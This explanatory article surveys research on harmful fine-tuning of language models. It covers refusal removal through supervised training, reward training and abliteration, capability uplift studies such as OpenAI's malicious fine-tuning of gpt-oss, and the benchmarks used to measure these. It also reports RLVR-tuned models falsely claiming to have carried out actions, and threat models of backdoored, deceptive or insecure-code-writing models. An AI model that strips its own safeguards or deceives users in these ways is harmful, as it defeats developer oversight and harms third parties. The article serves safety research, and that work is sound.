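# Harmful fine-tuning of language models: what attackers want beyond removing refusals

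## What fine-tuning changes, and who is harmed by it

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model so that it does damage. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune models on chosen sets of examples, smaller than those used in the original training, so that they write in a house style, sort support tickets or answer questions about tax law. The same procedure can undo the developer's restrictions. Most research on harmful fine-tuning deals with models that no longer refuse any request. An attacker may instead want, for example, a model that answers questions on one forbidden topic, has more skill in a dangerous field, subtly disparages a politician, writes code with a security flaw, or reproduces the text of a novel it memorised in training.

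### Where refusals come from

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of writing through the model, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which further training had turned into an assistant, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

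The stages that make this difference are called post-training. Developers train the model on example answers to instructions, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and more recently on tasks that a program can grade. Post-training also includes safety training. In the simplest version, which *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) takes as its starting point, the provider trains the model on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals. A refusal is thus a trained response in which the model declines a request it classes as harmful. Comparison data can strengthen this response because they also show the model which answers to avoid.

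Language models learn much from internet text that their developers don't want in answers, and safety training does not clearly erase it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks that adversaries can later target safety training to re-enable harmful capabilities. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) cite a proposed explanation that fine-tuning puts a shallow "wrapper" around a model but hardly changes its interior, and that later fine-tuning replaces the safety wrapper with another. This would explain why even harmless training data can weaken refusals. It remains a hypothesis, and it leaves open how much a determined trainer could add to the model's interior.

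### Training by imitation and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers to given prompts. As *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines it, the model learns to generate each token from the tokens before it, which is the task of pretraining again on a smaller and more carefully chosen text. Written as a loss, a number that training tries to make small, it looks like this:

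$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the wanted answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token, and $y_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before that one. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives the wanted token at that point a probability of $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$. Suppose the training set answers a harmful request with a reply that starts with "Here", and the model initially gives that word a probability of 0.01. The token adds about 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. The formula doesn't refer to harm, so the same loss that taught the model to refuse will teach it to comply if the answers in $D$ comply.

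Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works from scores. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, a program checks the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes the aim as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the checker's score and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over prompts from $D$ and over answers that the model itself samples. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under this name, used it for mathematics and for instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify. It kept the objective of earlier preference training and put a verification function where a learned reward model had been.

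For an attacker, SFT and RLVR differ mainly in the data they need. SFT needs finished answers, so an attacker who wants to teach a dangerous skill must already have good examples of it. RLVR needs only prompts and a way to score responses, but it can reinforce only what the model already produces some of the time. Published attacks mostly use SFT. Huang, Hu and colleagues have kept adding to the table of attacks in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024). The two entries that use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, date from September and October 2025.

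What an attacker can change also depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, keep them indefinitely, and change the training data, the loss, the architecture, or the weights themselves. Abliteration, for example, edits the weights directly to suppress the internal direction linked to refusing. A fine-tuning API gives much less control, because the customer uploads data and the provider can screen it before training its closed model on its own servers. OpenAI is phasing out this kind of access. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to start training jobs on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will lose it on January 6, 2027. Models already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model they were built on.

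### Three questions about an attacker's aim

Three questions describe an attacker's objective fairly completely: what should change in the model, whom the change harms, and what must stay the same.

Fine-tuning may change a model's willingness, ability, disposition, or access to memorised text. Willingness is whether the model complies with a request it could fulfil, and ability is how good its answer is. Disposition is what the model does unasked in response to an ordinary question. Access to memorised text is whether the model reproduces word for word the passages stored in its parameters.

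Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, separated willingness from ability early on. They define the goal of such an attack as using a language model to cause harm, or to conduct illegal activities, that safety training would otherwise prevent; phishing is their example, and they let the defender decide what counts as harm. The attacker may remove existing safety guards, or may train further on a harmful dataset to improve a harmful capability. One formula covers both:

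$$\theta[t^*] = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta[t]}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\,Y\big)$$

$M$ is the model, $\theta[t]$ its parameters after $t$ training steps, $X$ and $Y$ the prompts and target responses of the harmful dataset $D$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The attacker picks the best point $t^*$ reachable within a compute budget. This is ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, and no term distinguishes releasing a skill the model already has from teaching it a new one. The definition starts from a model "without harmful capabilities" and ends with one that does what it formerly refused to do, which conflates lacking a skill with refusing to use it. A defender who watches only the loss on harmful answers, or the output of a toxicity classifier, will see the same curve in either case. This is a weakness in an otherwise useful definition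 because the two cases need different remedies. Firmer refusals do nothing about a skill that the attacker can supply in the training data.

Who is harmed depends on what the attacker wants from the tuned model. Pelrine and colleagues, who attacked the GPT-4 fine-tuning API in 2023, mainly consider a malicious developer. If this developer removes the guardrails or extracts private information, they then use the model themselves and harm people outside the conversation. If they train the model to produce misinformation or put malicious links in code, the target is the end user, who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The paper also mentions an innocent developer who collects training data from users, which somebody else could poison. NIST makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "misuse enablement" for getting around restrictions on a system's outputs, and "integrity violation" for forcing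 the system to produce output that suits the attacker, which exploits the trust of those who rely on it.

The provider can also be a victim. Huang and colleagues describe customers who upload harmful data to frame the provider, which may face legal consequences because the harmful answers come from its own servers. They consider it more common for harmful data to get in by accident.

Attackers have two reasons to preserve a model's performance while removing its safety training: they want the model to be useful, and they want to hide the attack. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the altered model performs about as well as its safety-aligned counterpart, since a model that has lost its competence along with its refusals is no use to anyone. In the threat model of *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the attack succeeds because intact accuracy on the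 customer's stated task hides the loss of safety. A small experiment reported by Huang and colleagues supports this. Llama2-7B was given safety training, then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task with a varying share of harmful examples mixed in. Harmful answers rose substantially with that share, but accuracy on the sentiment task hardly fell, so a provider that checked only that task would not have noticed the change.

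How much concealment an attack needs depends on whom it harms. Rosati and colleagues say that harmful fine-tuning requires no stealth, unlike a backdoor, which hides a trigger in a model before release. This is true when someone downloads a model and is its only user. But stealth matters a great deal when the attacker needs strangers to trust the altered model or an API provider to accept the fine-tuning data.

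| Objective | What should change | Who suffers | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Willingness, on every topic | Third parties | General ability |
| Domain-selective unlocking | Willingness, in one field | Third parties | Refusals in other fields; general ability |
| Capability uplift | Ability in a dangerous field | Third parties | The general skills on which the new one rests |
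| Slanted or deceptive answers | Disposition | The model's own users | Normal answers and refusals elsewhere |
| Insecure code | Disposition | Users who run the code, and their customers | Code that works |
| Fraud, impersonation, persuasion | Willingness, and ability to imitate or convince | People who receive the messages | Fluency |
| Verbatim regurgitation | Access to memorised text | Rights holders; people whose data the model stored | The stored text itself |

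The rows overlap in practice. An attacker who wants capability will usually want willingness too, because added skill is of little use in a model that still refuses to use it. OpenAI's "malicious fine-tuning", which trains an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible to measure the worst case, belongs in the capability row.

Two surveys from 2026 cover less ground than the table. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, name as typical targets the removal of refusals, the insertion of triggers (hidden cues that switch on a chosen behaviour) and a shift towards biased content, all with performance on benign tasks nearly unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list five objectives:

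- target behaviour that appears when a trigger is present
- stealth on normal inputs
- persistence through later training, merging or repair
- subversion of the safety boundary
- transfer to other languages, tasks and model families

Only triggered behaviour and a subverted safety boundary are changes in what the model does. Stealth, persistence and transfer are properties an attacker might want any change to have. One easily overlooked aim in subverting the safety boundary is to make the model refuse harmless requests and so spoil it for its users.

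Neither list includes added skill in a dangerous field, although Rosati and colleagues had named it two years earlier. This is probably because both surveys come from computer security, where the attacker is usually an intruder corrupting somebody else's system rather than a person training a private copy to be better at something dangerous. Extracting memorised text falls between two of Wang and Luan's categories. They class harmful fine-tuning as an attack from data to model and training-data extraction as an attack from model to data, but fine-tuning a model to reproduce its training text is both.

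### What researchers measure

The harmful score measures how often, or how severely, a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. Huang and colleagues found that laboratories compute it differently. Some use a moderation model to flag harmful answers and report the flagged share, some have GPT-4 grade each answer on a five-point scale, and some search the text for set phrases. Pelrine and colleagues gave each model 520 requests and reported both the average grade from 1 to 5 and the share of answers that got a 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 averaged 1.07, and 0.8 percent of its answers got a 5.

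A capability score is the share of a benchmark's questions or tasks that a model gets right. An attacker hopes the score will hold steady on a general benchmark such as MMLU, a broad question-answering test. An attacker who wants uplift also hopes it will rise on a benchmark for a dangerous field. Neither kind of score can replace the harmful score. In *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of stress tests for altered models, the capability measures correlated with one another, as did the safety measures, but the two groups were largely independent.

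A refusal-based check asks a model harmful questions and counts how often it declines. This takes less work than grading the answers, but a model can fail to refuse and still give a worthless answer. One of the GPT-4 models that Pelrine and colleagues trained on passages from books gave top-grade harmful answers to 34.4 percent of requests, and it repeated or evaded the question on most of the others. The wording of the questions matters at least as much. Another of their models, trained entirely on harmless text, gave top-grade harmful answers to 3.5 percent of the plainly worded requests and to 80.8 percent after a simple change to the prompt.

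## The view that refusal removal is the attack that matters

On one view, the harmful fine-tuning attack to worry about is the one that makes a model stop refusing. The model has already learned something about malware, fraud and poisons in pretraining, and its refusals keep that knowledge from people who ask for it. An attacker who removes the refusals gets access to all of it at once, without having to choose a use beforehand or know anything about the subject. Removing refusals also costs little, so few attackers have reason to try anything more elaborate. On this view, defenders can focus on lowering one number, the harmful score, and expect most other dangers to shrink with it.

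### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

The view emerged in the autumn of 2023, soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Huang and colleagues' table of attacks lists five papers that appeared between October 4 and November 9 of that year, all reporting that a little further training undoes a model's safety training.

One of the five, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), needed only ten examples. The team took harmful requests with harmful answers from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic, and used them to train GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Before the attack, 1.8 percent of GPT-3.5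 Turbo's answers got a 5. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8 percent did. A hundred examples raised the figure only to 91.8 percent. Llama's share rose from 0.3 to 50 percent after ten examples and five updates of its parameters, and to about 80 percent after fifty examples.

The breadth of this attack matters more to the argument than its price, which drew attention. None of the training examples appeared in the test, and ten examples cannot teach a model the content of answers in eleven fields, so most of that content must have been in the model already. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". Huang and colleagues saw the same breadth when they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on one set of harmful examples and its loss also fell on harmful examples it had never seen.

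Attackers don't need harmful data. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to put obedience first, and the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers given the highest harmfulness grade rose from 0 to 87.3 percent. In a third, they used Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions, as an unsuspecting customer might. One pass through it raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. In this accidental case, safety weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. "Every harmful use at once" is therefore a fair description of the deliberate attacks but a less accurate one of accidental damage.

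Qi and colleagues study an attacker who wants to remove a model's guardrails. They note that attackers might have other aims in practice, but leave those outside the scope of their work. That limit is sensible for one paper and becomes a problem only when a whole field uses it to define harmful fine-tuning.

### One score to raise and one to hold steady

The survey by Huang and colleagues comes close to this view. In its threat model, a deliberate attacker wants to compromise the model's safety training and get harmful answers. The provider wants resistance, meaning that the model stays harmless after a customer's fine-tuning, and stability, meaning that the defence doesn't spoil the customer's task. Both terms come from Rosati and colleagues. The survey measures resistance by harmful score and stability by "fine-tune accuracy", which is the share of right answers where a task has right answers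 and a grade from GPT-4 where it doesn't. These measures come from earlier papers, which used names such as attack success rate, utility and helpfulness.

Two numbers of this kind give defenders a definite target. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe answers in with their 100 harmful ones, the rate of answers with the top harmfulness score fell from 91.8 to 23 percent. That is a real gain, but the rate was still more than ten times that of the untouched model. The survey lists over thirty later defences. Researchers make faster progress when they can rank defences than when they are arguing about what to count, and this is probably the best practical reason for focusing on refusals.

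The survey gives a narrow account of why someone would attack a model. Its deliberate attacker is the customer mentioned earlier, who wants to frame the provider. Legal trouble could shut a fine-tuning service permanently, and the survey cites SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, as the sort of law that might create the incentive. Refusal removal suits this motive very well, because someone who wants to embarrass a company needs answers that anyone would recognise as harmful, and it hardly matters whether they are correct. The survey even criticises one attack, which trains the model to answer in code, partly because coded answers would be poor evidence against the provider.

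But someone who wants to use the answers has other needs, above all that the answers be correct. The framing motive also doesn't apply when attackers download an open-weight model and run it themselves, since no provider serves the answers. The harmful score therefore fits the survey's attacker better than it fits most of the people governments and companies fear.

### Three routes to the same score

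If the harmful score captured what matters, two models with the same score would be about equally dangerous. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested this in *Behind Harmful Compliance* on two small open-weight assistants, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each model's refusals in three ways and compared the results.

For SFT, they used harmful answers to 64 prompts from AIR-Bench, a collection of requests that regulations and company policies forbid. For RLVR, they used prompts alone. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and they rewarded those that violated a safety policy more severely than the average of the four. The judge was another language model, so the rewards were not really verifiable, as the paper admits.

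Abliteration needs no training at all. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Kabir and Tiganj averaged the activations for harmful prompts at one layer, subtracted the average for harmless prompts, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector $v$ is the direction linked to refusing. They then edited selected weight matrices $W$:

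$$W' = (I - vv^{\top})\,W$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $vv^{\top}$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along $v$. The edited matrix gives the old output minus that part. For example, if $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and the old output was $(3, 4)$, the new output is $(0, 4)$. The model computes everything else as before, but these matrices can no longer write the signal that normally leads to a refusal.

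All three routes brought both models close to the maximum of 5 on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and the one Qi and colleagues had built. RLVR on a single category of harm also opened nearly all the others, which supports the claim that refusals tend to fall together. So far the results favour the view. The models differed greatly, however, in what else they could still do. These are their scores, in percent, on two tests of common sense and elementary science, one of school mathematics and one of programming:

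| Model | Version | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.5 | 65.7 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| | RLVR | 47.4 | 71.7 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| | Abliteration | 45.2 | 65.3 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| | SFT | 37.6 | 57.4 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 51.8 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.3 |
| | RLVR | 48.6 | 65.4 | 77.5 | 68.9 |
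| | Abliteration | 52.2 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 66.5 |
| | SFT | 32.5 | 49.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In the last row, Llama after SFT solved none of the programming problems in the test and almost none of the school mathematics problems, yet it scored 4.9 out of 5 for harmfulness on AdvBench. That score doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be in the hands of an attacker who needs a working program.

Some of this damage may come from how Kabir and Tiganj ran SFT, as they acknowledge, so their results don't show that SFT must ruin a model. Their learning rate (the size of each training step) was a hundred times as large for SFT as for RLVR. They also had trouble deciding when to stop SFT, because stopping early left the models less compliant than the RLVR models and continuing damaged them further. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds.

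The models also differed in how they rated the requests they had just learned to fulfil. Kabir and Tiganj showed each model a harmful request and asked whether it violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain actionable guidance. They derived the ratings from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible replies. The RLVR models gave roughly the same ratings as the original models. They rated requests as harmful and deserving of refusal, yet answered them when asked directly. In the SFT models, these judgements collapsed. Abliteration weakened them in Qwen but barely changed them in Llama.

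Anyone who hosts such a model can add a short instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request is unsafe. When Kabir and Tiganj did this, the harmful score of the RLVR version of Qwen dropped from 5.0 to 1.0, and that of the RLVR version of Llama from 5.0 to 2.7. The SFT version of Qwen dropped only from 4.8 to 4.1, but the SFT version of Llama dropped from 4.9 to 2.5, about as far as its RLVR counterpart. The paper's claim that SFT models, unlike RLVR models, are barely sensitive to the reminder therefore rests on Qwen alone. An attacker who controls the prompt would leave the reminder out.

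### Harmfulness at a fixed level of ability

One way to make the harmful score more useful is to count it only when the model remains capable. *TamperBench* does this for nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, five of them hardened in advance against tampering. For nearly every pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of training settings. It discarded any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, by more than a tenth of its original value, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

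They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the most specific and convincing answers. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 within the limit on lost ability, which is good evidence that the collapse of Kabir and Tiganj's Llama was avoidable. In a smaller trial with larger models, harmful fine-tuning took Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. These results are the best available evidence for the view, because they show that an attacker who has the weights can reliably get compliance and keep most of the model's general ability.

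The limit was necessary. When the team chose settings for harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B scored as very harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59 to 18 percent, and guessing would yield about 10 percent.

The earlier finding that safety and capability measures are largely independent rests on 48 pairings of model and attack. The team compared changes in the measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the pairings in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Changes in StrongREJECT scores had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in another safety benchmark, JailbreakBench, and −0.39 with changes in MMLU-Pro. "Largely independent" slightly overstates the second result, because models that became more harmful had a modest tendency to lose more ability, but the correlation is far too weak to predict one change from the other.

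Even a careful harmful score can mislead on its own. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two models refused about equally often, 12 and 10 percent of the time, but the small model wrote worse answers, so its lower score does not show that it resists tampering better. A defence can also lower the harmful score by making the model less capable. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with TAR, a method that rehearses attacks during safety training, refused 38 percent of requests after tampering, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary version. But even before any attack, it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version.

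### Compliance without correct answers

StrongREJECT gives high scores to answers that sound right, even if they are wrong. The view is weakest when answers are also checked for correctness. Kabir and Tiganj tested their models on another set of harmful requests using BabyBLUE, a benchmark designed to separate real harmful output from invention. The SFT and RLVR versions of Llama had scored almost the same on AdvBench, at 4.9 and 5.0. On the new set, the RLVR version gave compliant answers that passed the check to 66.4 percent of requests, compared with 30.9 percent for the SFT version. The gap arose partly because the SFT version complied less often and partly because fewer of its compliant answers were valid (67 against 82 percent).

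RLVR also rewarded compliance so heavily that the models began to comply with requests nobody could fulfil. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama answered as if they did 16 percent of the time, and the RLVR version did so 97 percent of the time. In one example, an RLVR model claimed to have carried out an action for which it had no tools. Such a model would serve novice attackers badly, because they can't check its answers. Fifty more steps of training, which rewarded the models for admitting what they could not do, partly fixed the problem. Llama's rate fell to 2 percent, with only a slight drop in its harmful compliance. Qwen's rate fell from 99 to 79 percent, which was still worse than the original Qwen's.

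These checks are automated and fall well short of showing that a person could carry out a dangerous project with the model's help. Showing that requires worst-case capability tests, which measure how good a model can become at the task itself.

The harmful score also does not measure the harm a model does when answering harmless questions. Better grading cannot fix this, because the test contains only harmful questions. A model could recommend the wrong drug dose to a parent or slip a flaw into an accountant's script, yet still refuse all 330 of Qi and colleagues' instructions and earn the lowest possible harmful score.

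Defenders of the view reply that anyone with a model that no longer refuses can ask it for propaganda, phishing messages or sabotaged code, and does not need to train a separate model for each. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) comes closest to making this argument in print. It reports that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave detailed, high-quality answers to arbitrary harmful requests, whereas earlier attacks had often removed the safeguards only in part or made the answers worse. It argues that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as also the release of its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will serve any malicious purpose "within its capabilities".

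The reply holds for a lone user who types the requests, and also for someone who runs a chatbot for the public. The operator writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that visitors never see. There, the operator can tell the model to disparage a candidate or push a worthless investment.

The reply covers only what a model can do "within its capabilities". No instruction will produce a synthesis route that the model has never learned, so an attacker who needs one must add the knowledge or find it elsewhere. The reply also fails once the attacker no longer controls the prompt. If a hospital downloads a model from a stranger and writes its own system prompt, the stranger can't instruct the model, so any harmful behavior has to be in the weights before the download.

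## The view that added capability is what matters

A model that answers every dangerous question but gets the answers wrong adds little danger. Some developers and safety researchers therefore care more about how capable an attacker could make a model than about how readily the altered model complies. They also ask what else the attacker could have used. If anyone can already download three models that do the dangerous task equally well, a fourth changes little, whether or not it refuses. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what is already available.

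Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued for this view in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using an experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of about 117 billion parameters that the company released in August 2025. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests the published model, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. They instead used malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which they acted as the attacker before release, with better tools than most attackers have.

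### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The team imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement-learning software, can collect training examples in a dangerous field, and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

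The researchers trained for willingness and ability separately. For willingness, they added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. This anti-refusal training brought refusals close to zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In domain training, they then tried to make the model better at biology or hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist questions, some of which a novice would not have the expertise to assemble. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden string. They also tested a version with only the anti-refusal training, which helps to show how much the domain training contributed.

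Three of the comparison models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, represented what anyone could already download. OpenAI's closed model o3 represented roughly what an attacker might get from a commercial service by trickery. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

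### A score of zero that meant refusal

The paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set the biology results beside the scores of human experts:

| Test | Expert score, in percent | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20 | Released model 0.0; above the experts after MFT |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63 (80th percentile); 80 (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
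| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42 (median); 54 (a stricter baseline) | Below both, even after MFT |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4 (80th percentile) | Below, even after MFT |

The released model scored 0.0 on the long questions because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure its knowledge. Once it stopped refusing and had its extra training, it did better than the experts. METR (2025), which evaluates dangerous capabilities and reviewed the experiment for OpenAI, had asked the company to state which failures were refusals and which were due to lack of ability.

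Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. The questions in the other three tests are mostly harmless, and the model rarely refused them, so anti-refusal training can explain little of any gain there. Training on data aimed specifically at finding errors in laboratory procedures didn't bring the model up to expert level. Running several copies of the model and taking their most common answer didn't help on the multiple-choice test of unwritten know-how. These results count against the view that domain training is the main source of danger, since much of the attacker's gain came from the model's willingness to answer and a better search tool.

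The fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except the one on unwritten know-how, where it led by a point. OpenAI's model card reports results for the release version rather than a near-final one, and in those results o3 leads on that test too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points in o3's favour. These margins are so small that it hardly matters which model scored higher.

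The fine-tuned model generally scored highest among the open models, though often by a small margin. On the unpublished procedures, gpt-oss beat its open rivals by a statistically significant margin even without malicious fine-tuning. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capability already publicly available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released it.

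### Why training in hacking gained so little

Fine-tuning produced smaller gains in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 and slightly above the original model, a gain smaller than the margin of error. The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an intruder must link several steps together, and no model completed any of them unaided.

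The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there was no hidden ability for anti-refusal training to release. Web access didn't help much because the fine-tuned model made no attempt to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, or dropping a promising approach too early, which have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for general work with tools, and a few hundred hacking exercises could not fix the weaknesses that remained. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions didn't help, and no other method the team tried added more than four points.

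Attackers can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the value of repeated attempts with this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\bigr)$$

Here pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts, $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. With $p = 0.1$, twelve independent attempts solve about 72 percent of challenges, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ they solve only about 31 percent. Fitting the curve to the model's results, the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. This is a long extrapolation from a simple formula, but it suggests who would benefit. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, while someone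 breaking into a live network would probably get noticed.

### Dangerous capability at different model sizes

If fine-tuning adds little skill, most of the danger comes from what the base model can already do, and larger models can do more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how this changes with size. They combined ability and willingness in one number:

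$$E = A \times C$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose harmless questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. $C$ is the share of openly dangerous requests with which the model complies, and $E$ is its "effective dangerous capability". The safety gap is the rise in $E$ when someone removes the safeguards. To keep refusals from lowering $A$, the team counted whichever letter from A to D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even where it would otherwise have refused. Without this step, refusals could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge, as they could be with the 0.0 for gpt-oss.

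They tested five Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or, for all but the largest, by abliteration. Accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them did raise compliance, from under 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. The original 70B model already complied fairly often. If the smallest and largest models each complied with 5 percent of requests, $E$ would be about 0.03 and 0.04. At 95 percent compliance, it would be 0.52 and 0.81. A developer who tests only intact models will therefore miss nearly all the growth in danger that comes with size. The gap between intact and modified models also widened with size in Qwen-2.5, the other family tested.

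However, an obedient model that knew nothing would get 25 percent right by guessing among the four letters, which would give it an $E$ of about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues did not grade the answers to the dangerous requests for correctness, and they acknowledge that a model may do worse on those than on harmless exam questions. They also found damage that the multiple-choice test did not show. After supervised fine-tuning, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliteration did almost no damage. Because the toolkit removes safeguards without teaching any new skill, its results are a lower bound on what a serious attacker could achieve.

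### From exam scores to the laboratory

These figures all come from models taking tests, but a novice who wants to misuse biology has to get living cells to grow. Until recently, studies of whether a language model helps with this were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

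The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This null result is weak evidence that language models don't help, and somewhat better evidence that they didn't make most novices competent at virology in eight weeks.

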